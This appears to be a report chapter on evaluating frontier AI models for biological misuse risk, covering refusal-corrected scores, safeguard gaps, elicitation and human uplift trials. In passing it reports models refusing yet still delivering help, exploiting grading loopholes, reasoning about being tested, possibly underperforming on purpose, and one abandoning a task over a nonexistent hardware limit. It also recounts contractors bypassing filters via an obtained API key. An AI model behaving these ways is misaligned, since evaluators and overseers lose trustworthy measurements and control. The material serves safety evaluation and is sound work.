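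The gap between the lowest and highest possible scores always equals the refusal rate, r, so a model that refuses 90% of a test leaves an uncertainty of 90 percentage points. In SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of a test of practical laboratory questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. GPT-5.5 refused almost none and scored 64.7%. Both of the other models did better on the questions they answered, so a refusal-corrected ranking puts GPT-5.5 behind a model that attempted less than a tenth of the test. If Opus 4 answered exactly a tenth and got 70% of that right, its score on the whole test could have been anything from 7% to 97%. In its charts, SecureBio fades results with more than 25% refusals and adds a warning sign to those with more than 90%.

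A large difference in refusal rates can also reverse the ranking of two models. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of questions and scored 57.2% on those it answered. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% and scored 53.2% on those it answered. If refusals count as zero, GPT-5.4 drops to about 48%, while GPT-5.5 stays above 50%.

OpenAI reports two scores for GPT-5.4 on one of its own tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting and an indicative threshold of 80%. The model originally scored 65%. When OpenAI counted the model's refusals, and the answers it had kept incomplete for safety, as correct, the score rose to 83.8%. The difference of about eleven questions moved the model from below the threshold to above it.

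The higher figure, which counts every refusal as correct, is the right one for ruling out a dangerous ability. If a model still scores below the threshold, refusals can't explain the low score. A score above the threshold is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

All of these methods depend on evaluators being able to tell when a model has refused, which was difficult with GPT-5.5. In SecureBio's protein-design tasks, it would often say that it couldn't help and then suggest a less hazardous alternative. Sometimes it kept working on the alternative until it had met much of the original goal. On the planning task, it stated a refusal in every run but still scored above zero. On another task, it kept using its tools after refusing, and in some runs it completed the task. In a separate set of agent tasks, it partly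 or completely refused in 23% of its attempts at one task, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer.

SecureBio noticed that the model's raw accuracy on several tasks was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, which means that some runs with a refusal still contained correct answers. Its refusal-corrected scores leave these runs out, which discards evidence that the model could do some of the work, as would counting them as zero. A simple count of refusals also makes the safeguards look better than they are, because it treats these runs as successes even though the user received help. It would be better to record separately whether the model declined and how much useful content it produced.

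A refusal-free variant avoids most of this trouble. With r at zero, the three scores are the same.

### Three OpenAI models in 2026

SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra within about eight months, and each time it had more versions to work with.

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for a week in April, with filters off and refusals on. The written test scores are reliable because the model answered nearly every question. Results on the sensitive tasks were harder to interpret, because refusals hid some of the model's ability and, with the filters off, SecureBio couldn't tell how much help a customer could get. On BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals, GPT-5.5 declined fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 had. But GPT-5.4 had been tested with its filters on, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse after release. Three specialists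 also questioned the model by hand, but it refused so often in two specialists' own areas of virology that they found it hard to establish how much it knew.

The assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol added a refusal-free variant. On the agent task described at the start of this section, which concerns the screening of DNA orders, the launch candidate refused and the refusal-free variant achieved a record score. SecureBio needed both results to learn how capable the model was and that it would normally decline. The specialists also used the refusal-free variant for their manual assessment, so refusals no longer limited what they could find out.

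After the model's first release, SecureBio used BioTIER again, this time to test its safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that good safeguards refuse dangerous requests without blocking harmless ones, so the benchmark includes both kinds. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models block over 90% of high-risk prompts by combining refusals with filters.

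A model can therefore refuse one conspicuous task and still respond to about a third of a broader set of high-risk prompts. This is a poor result, but it doesn't mean that a third of attacks would succeed. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers all along that chain. If a project needed answers to five such prompts, and each had an independent 34% chance of being answered, all five would be answered about 0.5% of the time. But the chances may not be independent. If the safeguards consistently miss one area, someone working in that area could get every answer they need.

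The 66% figure may also not apply to the product most people use. SecureBio ran the test after the limited release to trusted organisations in June, and the wider release followed in July. OpenAI planned to still reserve the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users after the wider release, so trusted users and other users may have had different safeguards.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had the same checkpoint with several sets of safeguards, including a refusal-free variant, a version with filters off and versions with everything on. The most important finding came from the version with filters off. Earlier OpenAI models tested this way had refused every request on the screening task, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%, so the model's own tendency to refuse had largely disappeared. The refusal-free variant scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%,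 so the underlying ability had barely changed.

Testing the other two kinds of version would not have revealed this. The refusal-free variant has no refusals to lose, and in the versions with full safeguards, the filters blocked every request. An evaluator who tested only the finished product would have reported a perfect result without knowing that it depended on the filters alone.

SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6, eleven days before the public release. The new filters-off version refused every request on the task. This is a good example of testing early enough to change a model. It is weaker evidence about the model's refusals in general, because OpenAI knew which behaviour SecureBio had found and could have corrected only that behaviour. Tasks that OpenAI hadn't seen would be a better check.

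The 2.1% figure probably also makes the early version look somewhat worse than it was, because in some runs that version replaced the hazardous part of the task with something harmless before continuing. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but warns that a user could still use the help for something dangerous.

### What can change after testing

Even a careful assessment describes a model only at the time of testing. On World-Class Biology, the pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April scored 53.2%, but OpenAI's later summary of SecureBio's work lists 59.7% for GPT-5.5. The released model may have been more capable than the checkpoint, or the settings or marking may have changed. The 6.5-point gap is more than two-thirds of the nine-point improvement that SecureBio reported from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

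A model's name can also cover more than one version. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the July versions stayed in use in two of its products, Codex and Work. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI treated the new versions as High in biology and chemistry and applied the same safeguards. However, a score from the July version of a model is only indirect evidence about the August version.

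Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. A test of the underlying model's capabilities is relevant to both, but the safeguards on each have to be tested separately.

The safeguards change too. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests, and checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful content and research with possible dangerous uses. This made any refusal rate from launch day out of date. Safeguards also differ between users of the same model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk. An evaluator wouldn't see this stricter behaviour from an ordinary account, but might see only the stricter behaviour if the test questions got the account flagged.

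*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model, because companies may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms and to different groups of users. This seems right, and it need not add much work. Configurations with the same checkpoint and similar tools can share most of the ability tests, and only the safeguard tests have to be repeated.

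Specialist models also need new ability tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery that OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further. OpenAI didn't repeat GPT-5.5's evaluations outside biology because the two models are comparable there. The extra training is meant to make the model better at biology, so GPT-5.5's scores can't rule out new abilities in that field.

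These models are available through trusted-access programmes, which give vetted organisations abilities that the public doesn't get. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) records that the programme opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September, and that they will get the latest Rosalind models as these come out. An organisation can therefore pass the vetting and later receive a much stronger model than the one available at the time. To keep the vetting adequate, OpenAI has to reconsider it as the models improve, just as it reconsiders filters.

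For a trusted user whose filters are off, the filters-off version is the deployed system. The early result for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore more serious than the perfect score with full safeguards suggests. The model would rarely have refused the screening task for such a user, leaving only the vetting and any monitoring to prevent misuse. GovAI supports trusted access for legitimate research but wants developers to add oversight when they relax a model's restrictions.

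### Access outside the tested configuration

Some people may reach a model by a route that the developer did not assess. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking filters for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

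This happened because traffic from the platforms carried a flag meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic therefore had no routine record that would have alerted it. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models, described in CB-1.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message sent through the platforms in this period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations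 were short.

That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how reliably Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous conversations, because the staff would not have seen any transcript it failed to flag. Still, if many of the 50,000 people had been trying to misuse the models, a search of every message would probably have found clearer signs of it.

The case also exposed a mistake in Anthropic's earlier assessment. In February the company had rated the remaining risk as very low, counting the filters among its protections. In its August report, the company acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and raised its rating of the risk at that time to low. The rating changed because the company had revised its account of who could use the model without filters, while the model's measured ability stayed the same.

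In a second incident involving the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological filters. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

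In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from the two incidents that if someone claims to have got around the filters, there is a good chance they found a route where the filters weren't running. Safeguard tests usually focus on whether a clever request can get through the filters. They can't detect this kind of failure because the evaluators send their requests by a route where the filters are on.

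Finding such gaps requires listing every way people can reach a model, including through access given to contractors, staff and business partners, and checking that the filters and logs work on each one. Anthropic hopes its disclosure will prompt other developers to look for the same problem. It also believes the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar gaps it doesn't know about.

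## Bringing out the full ability of the deployed system

A model without refusals can still score poorly because the evaluators ran the test badly. They may have worded the task poorly, allowed too little computing time or left out software that any customer has. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to perform at its best "elicitation".

The simplest thing to test is the bare model, which answers each question once. Its score is a lower bound on what a determined user could achieve, because a user who can run a model in several ways can choose the best one. If S₁ is the bare score and S₂ to Sₙ are the scores with various additions, then

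ability ≥ max(S₁, S₂, ..., Sₙ)

Some additions make a model worse, but the user can leave those out. The ability measured in testing rarely equals the system's full ability, since no evaluator can try everything.

Picking the highest score overstates the model's ability, because part of any high score is luck. If five ways of running a model are equally good, and each score has an independent standard error of 4 points, the highest of the five scores will be nearly 5 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the method on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

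### Prompts and repeated attempts

A better prompt can supply something the model needs, or bring out knowledge that it would not otherwise use. The published evidence from biology is mixed. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) had seven models operate two specialised biological programs. They wrote up to four versions of each prompt, adding biological detail each time to imitate users with more expertise. The detail helped on the easiest target, and one common error disappeared once the prompt stated a figure that models had been getting wrong. On a harder target, the models did noticeably worse as the detail increased, although refusals by some of the strongest models make this result hard to interpret.

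Lee and colleagues conclude that even people with deep knowledge of biology may struggle to predict which details in a prompt will help, so a single careful, detailed prompt may still be a poor one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends several runs with varied wording, which takes fewer resources than most other kinds of elicitation.

Repeated attempts help in a more predictable way. If a model succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

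1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, but this only helps a user who can tell which attempt worked. A novice can see that a program has crashed, but may not be able to tell which of five explanations of a failed experiment is right. Retrying helps most on long tasks. A ten-step task with an 80% chance of success at each step succeeds 11% of the time. One retry at each failed step raises that to 66%, provided that the user or the model notices the failure.

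For World-Class Biology, SecureBio runs each model at least ten times and reports its accuracy over all the runs. This average is fair for written questions, where the user has no answer key. When users can check a task's results, they can keep trying until an attempt works, so an average understates what they could achieve. Lee and colleagues report how many of ten attempts succeeded, so readers can work out either the average or the success rate with repeated attempts.

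### Computing time

Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and more computing time lets them explore more approaches and check their work. OpenAI compared its life-science model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that runs with roughly ten times as much computation. GPT-5.5 Pro did better on the tests of virology and of knowledge about creating biological threats. On those subjects, extra computing time helped more than extra training in other parts of biology.

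To find out whether a model would do better with more computing effort, evaluators have to run that same model at several budgets. Comparing different models can hide the benefit of extra effort, because stronger models use it better. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested agents on 111 tasks that involve interpreting real biological data, and measured computing effort in tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. GPT-5.6 Luna used the most tokens and got only 25% to 27% of its answers right, while Claude Opus 5 reached 43% with about 320,000 tokens per run.

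Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, another of its 2026 models, did not reach CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. One of the automated tests behind this conclusion was a task in modelling and designing biological sequences. Anthropic also gave the task to people and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model had a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and one million tokens.

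Outside reviewers of Anthropic's published evidence converted both budgets into dollars. One million tokens cost $50 at the price of the related Claude Fable 5.1. Scientists who combine machine learning with biology earn the equivalent of about $150 to $250 an hour, so two hours at the lower rate cost $300 and three hours at the higher rate cost $750. On these figures, the people's budget was 6 to 15 times the model's. The reviewers' own estimate is lower, at 2 to 10 times, perhaps because it accounts for the graphics processor.

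An attacker would care more about whether extra spending improves the design than about whether the model and the specialist cost the same. If the model's score had levelled off well before one million tokens, a larger budget would have made no difference. If it was still rising by, say, 3 points with each doubling, 6 to 15 times as many tokens would have added about 8 to 12 points. For the price of one specialist's session, someone could also run the task 6 to 15 separate times and keep the best design, if they could recognise it.

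The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, publish scores at several budgets or justify the one it chose. Scores at several budgets would be the most useful, because they would show whether the limit affected the model's performance. The reviewers weren't certain that the test had understated the model's ability, and they agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2. Anthropic's case rested mostly on expert judgement, so a higher score on this one task would probably not have reversed the decision.

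### Retrieval and specialist tools

Retrieval should help most when an answer exists somewhere but the model hasn't memorised it. In the RAND study it added very little, because the files that came with each program already contained nearly everything the task required. Lee and colleagues thought further searching could even distract the models.

Running the same questions with and without retrieval and tools is a good way to measure what they contribute. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* describes a newer version of LAB-Bench that evaluators can run with the bare model, with tools that the model's provider supplies, or with an agent in a sealed-off computer environment. If only the agent's score is available, nobody can tell how much of it came from the tools. This doesn't matter much for a decision about release, since an attacker would have the tools too, but it matters more for predicting how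 the score will change when the tools improve.

OpenAI gives its models specialist resources in the tests for its Critical level. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol had to predict laboratory results for 1,000 protein variants. It had 5,000 examples with known results, the output of a specialised protein model, a graphics processor, a programming environment and web search. OpenAI scores the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering of the variants and 0 means an ordering no better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. A simple method based on a protein model scored 0.288, so the general model added a good deal to what the specialist tool could do. But GPT-5.5 had already scored 0.528, and both scores are below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 0.600.

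Lee and colleagues tested an earlier step, whether a model can choose the right program. Many models scored around 80% on 32 questions about what various biological programs do, but many scores fell to between 30% and 70% on 29 questions that described a particular design goal. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The second set may have been harder, since the researchers wrote it separately instead of adding context to the first.

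Many models often operated the two programs successfully, but few did so every time. Failures typically came from one small mistake in an otherwise sensible approach. Grok 4.3 often gave up because it treated its computer as too weak to run the program, although its instructions stated otherwise. A user could have corrected this in one sentence, but the study allowed no conversation after the first prompt. Lee and colleagues list this restriction as a reason their results may underestimate the risk.

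The task was also easier than a real project because the researchers had already downloaded the programs and installed the supporting software, and they did not test whether any design would work in a laboratory. The study had no comparison group of people working without a model.

### Agent scaffolds

An agent scaffold lets a model plan, use tools, look at the results and try again. Most developers now sell one, so for many customers it is part of the deployed system. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's support for testing GPT-5.6 Sol included a guide to setting up its scaffold, Codex.

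Codex made no visible difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's best scores on three of SecureBio's written tests. SecureBio published the scores without Codex, and OpenAI published the best score from any of SecureBio's configurations.

| Test | Without Codex | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | about 54% | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | about 60% | 60.0% |
| World-Class Biology | about 68% | 68.3% |

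The best configuration was not clearly ahead of the one without Codex, so Codex did not raise any score noticeably. This is not surprising, because these tests consist of separate questions that require little planning.

Scaffolds matter more when the model has to work with data. Wang and colleagues ran several models under more than one scaffold, with three attempts at each task. The table gives the share of correct answers, excluding refusals, under the developer's own scaffold (Claude Code, Codex or Grok Build) and under another scaffold, PI.

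| Model | Developer's scaffold | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 38% |
| Grok 4.6 | 44% | 42% |

With 111 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about nine points, so some of these gaps may be chance. Still, no scaffold was best for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol looks weaker than its predecessor under Codex but clearly stronger under PI. A developer that cleared the new model because it scored below the old one could have reached the opposite conclusion with a different scaffold.

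Scaffolds also affect how often a model refuses. Opus 4.8 scored 100% on one category of task under PI and 58% under Claude Code, partly because it refused tasks under PI that it attempted and failed under Claude Code. But refusals don't explain the pattern in the table. When Wang and colleagues count them as failures, Opus 5 still does better under Claude Code (42% against 35%) and GPT-5.6 Sol still does better under PI (25% against 21%).

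Scaffolds matter more on longer tasks. In SecureBio's open-ended sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol planned and carried out a long scientific project, keeping a structured record and delegating parts to subordinate agents. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio concluded that the model could give substantial uplift to laboratory experts with little computing experience. Testing the model on written questions without a scaffold would probably not have revealed this.

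They also make it harder to tell whether a success is real. METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, where length is the time a person needs. The model often exploited loopholes in the tasks. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), the estimate is 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. Any biological task that a computer marks could have the same problem, so evaluators have to read at least some of the transcripts before they trust a high score.

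### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can add knowledge or skills that no prompt would bring out. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which has extra training in biology, scored 63.2% on questions about real laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. It also matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all of OpenAI's biological safety tests except virology troubleshooting, which OpenAI had not specifically trained it on. The benefit seems to depend on how close the training data is to the test. An attacker would choose data close to their goal, so a developer's own specialist product is a poor guide to the worst case.

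OpenAI studied the worst case before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned version did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might increase biological capability slightly but did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

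OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached the High threshold, even after fine-tuning with some of the best training methods in the field. This is much stronger evidence than a low score from a model without that fine-tuning. Few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI can, so the result suggests that nearly all of them would also fall short of the threshold.

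The conclusion still depends on the rating of o3, a model that outscored 94% of virologists on the VCT. Someone who thinks o3 should have counted as High will find the comparison with it less reassuring. On most of the biological tests, OpenAI found another open-weight model that matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, so the release added little by itself. The weakness of this second comparison is that its baseline moves with each new model.

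### Weights that anyone can download

Elicitation matters more for open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw them if it later discovers that testing underestimated their abilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models largely lack the safeguards that companies place around deployed models.

Users can apply any later improvement in prompts, scaffolds and training methods to the old weights. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for such improvements, or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time. For open weights, only the margin helps, because a developer can do very little about a problem it finds a year later.

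Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open model for programming. Its chemical and biological tests include public benchmarks, private tests of dual-use abilities and private tests based on work with harmful agents or stand-ins for them. Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe, either by giving people with low or moderate skill access to medium-impact weapons or by giving highly skilled people access to high-impact biological weapons. The weight this conclusion deserves depends on how well the testers drew out the model's abilities. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss sets a sensible standard, which is to test both the released version and the versions that a malicious party could feasibly make.

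The RAND study included three open-weight models from April 2026: DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. They were about as reliable as the closed models on the simpler protein-design task, though Lee and colleagues warn that the task was too basic to reveal a gap in more advanced ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 declined much of the work with viral proteins, while the open models refused far less often. SecureBio found a similar difference when it ran BioTIER on 52 models, and no open-weight model was nearly as cautious as the most cautious closed ones. Better refusals would make casual misuse of an open model harder, but would not stop anyone able to retrain it.

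### Signs that a test has missed something

The clearest sign that a test understates a system's ability is a score that is still rising at the largest budget the evaluators tried. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 plots success on a cybersecurity test against the number of tokens, with time limits of two and six hours. A curve that has flattened is some evidence that more computing time of the same kind wouldn't help, though a different scaffold or further training still might.

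Another sign is a failure that a competent user could easily fix, such as Grok's mistake about its computer. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes such problems from real limits on ability, and says that very uneven results on similar tasks may point to a fault in the test.

Some low scores are harder to interpret. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the right decision was to wait for another experiment because the evidence conflicted. Claude Opus 5 often named the missing experiment but made a firm decision anyway, and it failed all eight attempts that counted. An expert would have got the right answer from its reasoning, but a novice might well have followed its wrong conclusion, so whether the score of zero understates the model's ability depends on who is using it.

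A model may also realise that it is being tested. OpenAI looks for what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more than GPT-5.5 on tests that mainly covered behaviour, and very rarely in simulations of ordinary use. OpenAI says that evaluators can treat affected tests much like tests whose questions have leaked into the training data. Recognising a test could raise or lower a biological score, because a model might try harder, take shortcuts or become more cautious. A model could also underperform deliberately, so evaluators need to consider this before taking a low score as the limit of its ability.

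### How much elicitation is enough

A company's best engineers, with a large computing budget and the ability to retrain the model, may get results no likely attacker could match. If their score decides which safeguards apply, the company may restrict legitimate researchers because of an ability that exists only in its laboratory. Trials in which novices using models did worse than the models alone give this objection some support.

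The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers match their elicitation effort to what relevant attackers could realistically do with their resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes one policy that takes this approach and includes fine-tuning, multiple agents and better tools among its methods. The policy scored 75% on this point, losing marks for not specifying attackers' assumed resources. That assumption is the difficult part, because a developer that assumes attackers have few resources can justify putting little effort into elicitation.

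The right assumption depends on the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 concern experts and well-resourced teams, who could afford large computing budgets and might well build their own scaffolds, so maximum elicitation is a reasonable model of what they would do. The objection is stronger for thresholds that concern novices, though they may also get web search and an agent scaffold with a current product. Fine-tuning takes skill, but only one person has to do it if they then share the resulting model.

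Even thorough elicitation can't supply the judgement that a novice lacks. Developers could report two scores, one with maximum elicitation and one with the settings an ordinary customer gets. If both scores are below a threshold, the case for ruling out the danger is fairly strong. If only the score with maximum elicitation is above it, the developer has reason to apply safeguards while finding out how much of that ability people can use.

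## Trials with people on planning and computer tasks

Evaluators need trials with human participants to measure how much of a model's ability people can use. They randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Most published trials use tasks done on paper or a computer, which are cheaper and safer than laboratory work.

Four of these trials show how the method has developed. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people. Anthropic ran a smaller trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026), from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and others, describes a trial that let novices choose among many models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for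 CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a trial by Amazon and the outside evaluator Nemesys Insights that covered all four CBRN domains.

| Trial | Participants | Time | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology experts, 50 students | up to 5 hours for five tasks | outside biosecurity specialists |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | up to two days | Deloitte |
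| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | up to 1.5 to 13 hours per task | answer keys and rubrics |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices | 6 hours, plus 4 for one group | 67 experts |

### Choosing the participants and the comparison

A trial meant to inform a threshold about novices has to define who counts as one. Zhang and colleagues used people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology did the written tests, and another 47 with technical training and some programming experience did the coding tasks. OpenAI required its students to have taken only one university biology course, but they were more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of 25.

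For the chemical, biological and radiological tasks, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one relevant college-level course but excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. They argue that people with no training couldn't act on a model's instructions, and that experts would inflate the measured effect because they already know so much. The argument about experts is weak, since random assignment puts them in both groups and the comparison cancels out what they already know. The degree limit also excludes some of the people developers worry about. Anthropic counts an undergraduate science degree as a basic background for its CB-1 threshold, so a trial with this limit tests people at the lower end of that range.

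Researchers cannot recruit real attackers for these trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who have run uplift trials, and point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the students and professionals who take part instead differ from attackers in their motives and constraints.

The control group should have the same resources a malicious user would have without the model. This usually means the internet, but search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so Zhang and colleagues had control participants use a search setting that leaves them out. OpenAI warned its control group that using any generative model would disqualify them, and a proctor watched the experts' screens.

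Giving both groups extra help can hide uplift. On the longest task in Zhang and colleagues' study, every participant received the published paper the task was based on, so a model could not help by finding it. The control group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Evaluators also have to decide which version of the model people get. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its trial. OpenAI gave its experts a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse, but gave the students the ordinary one. The students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. They gained less from GPT-4 than the experts did, and the safeguards may be part of the reason.

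### Time, training and grading

OpenAI's participants spent 20 to 30 minutes on each task, and only two of the 100 failed to finish within the five-hour session. Someone planning an attack could spend months. A longer trial might well show more uplift, because in Zhang and colleagues' study people with models kept improving on most tests while the control group's scores hardly changed. But those tasks lasted hours, and over several months a person with only the internet might catch up by working through a textbook or taking a course.

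Security limits how long and how large a trial can be. OpenAI held its sessions live and under supervision, and confiscated the experts' phones. It also kept the sample small, partly because each trial exposes a new group of people to information about creating biological threats.

Training matters because many people don't know how to get the most out of a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard that Ho and Berg used to check companies' reports, draws on interviews about this problem. Participants often use the model less than researchers expect, and may not realise they can upload a photograph of an experiment. Most interviewees thought participants should have training, or already know the tools, if a trial is meant to show the most a model could do. Some had also seen people rely on a model too much.

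OpenAI taught its participants how to get better answers and warned them that the model might invent some. Without such training, a trial measures how much the model helps people with their current skills. An AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used such a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

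Someone then has to judge the plans, ideally without knowing who had the model, but writing style can reveal this. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers from people with models were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. Gupta and colleagues' facilitators removed remarks that revealed use of the model before experts saw the plans, but couldn't remove the style.

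Length can also affect the score. OpenAI noticed that models tend to write down every relevant detail, whereas people searching the internet may find a detail and not record it. A higher score for completeness may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better knowledge.

### Difference or ratio

Evaluators can compare two scores by subtracting one from the other or by dividing them, and the choice can change which result looks most worrying, as three tests from Zhang and colleagues' study show.

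| Test | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| A coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |

Models helped most on the Virology Capabilities Test when measured by the ratio, but least when measured by the difference. The ratio is high mainly because the control group scored little better than the roughly 3% expected from guessing.

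A low control score also makes the ratio unstable. Suppose each group has ten people, and four succeed with the model. If one person succeeds without it, the ratio is 4. If two do, the ratio is 2, and if nobody does, it is infinite. One chance success or failure can therefore make the effect look modest or alarming, while the difference between the groups' success rates stays between 20 and 40 percentage points.

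High control scores cause the opposite problem, because they cap the ratio. Nobody can score above 100%, so a control score of 40% limits the ratio to 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues, who favour the ratio, give 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should concern evaluators. No model could reach that against a control group scoring above 20%, even if everyone who used it produced a perfect plan. A ratio threshold therefore becomes harder to reach as people get better at the task without the model.

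Differences between scores can also mislead. A rise from 0% to 5% and a rise from 60% to 65% are both 5 points, but only the first means that people can do something they couldn't do before. Publishing both raw scores mostly solves this, because readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

Zhang and colleagues' main result is neither a difference nor an ordinary ratio. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. If p₁ is the accuracy with models and p₀ the accuracy without them, the odds ratio is

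[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it roughly 3.5 times as high. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when both scores are low, but the gap between them grows as scores rise. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% has an odds ratio of 4, although accuracy is only 1.6 times as high. If the control group's accuracy is 5%, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with models.

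A model can also make people worse at a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. In 2024, OpenAI ran statistical tests only for improvement, which is reasonable when the only worry is that the model helps.

### The early trials

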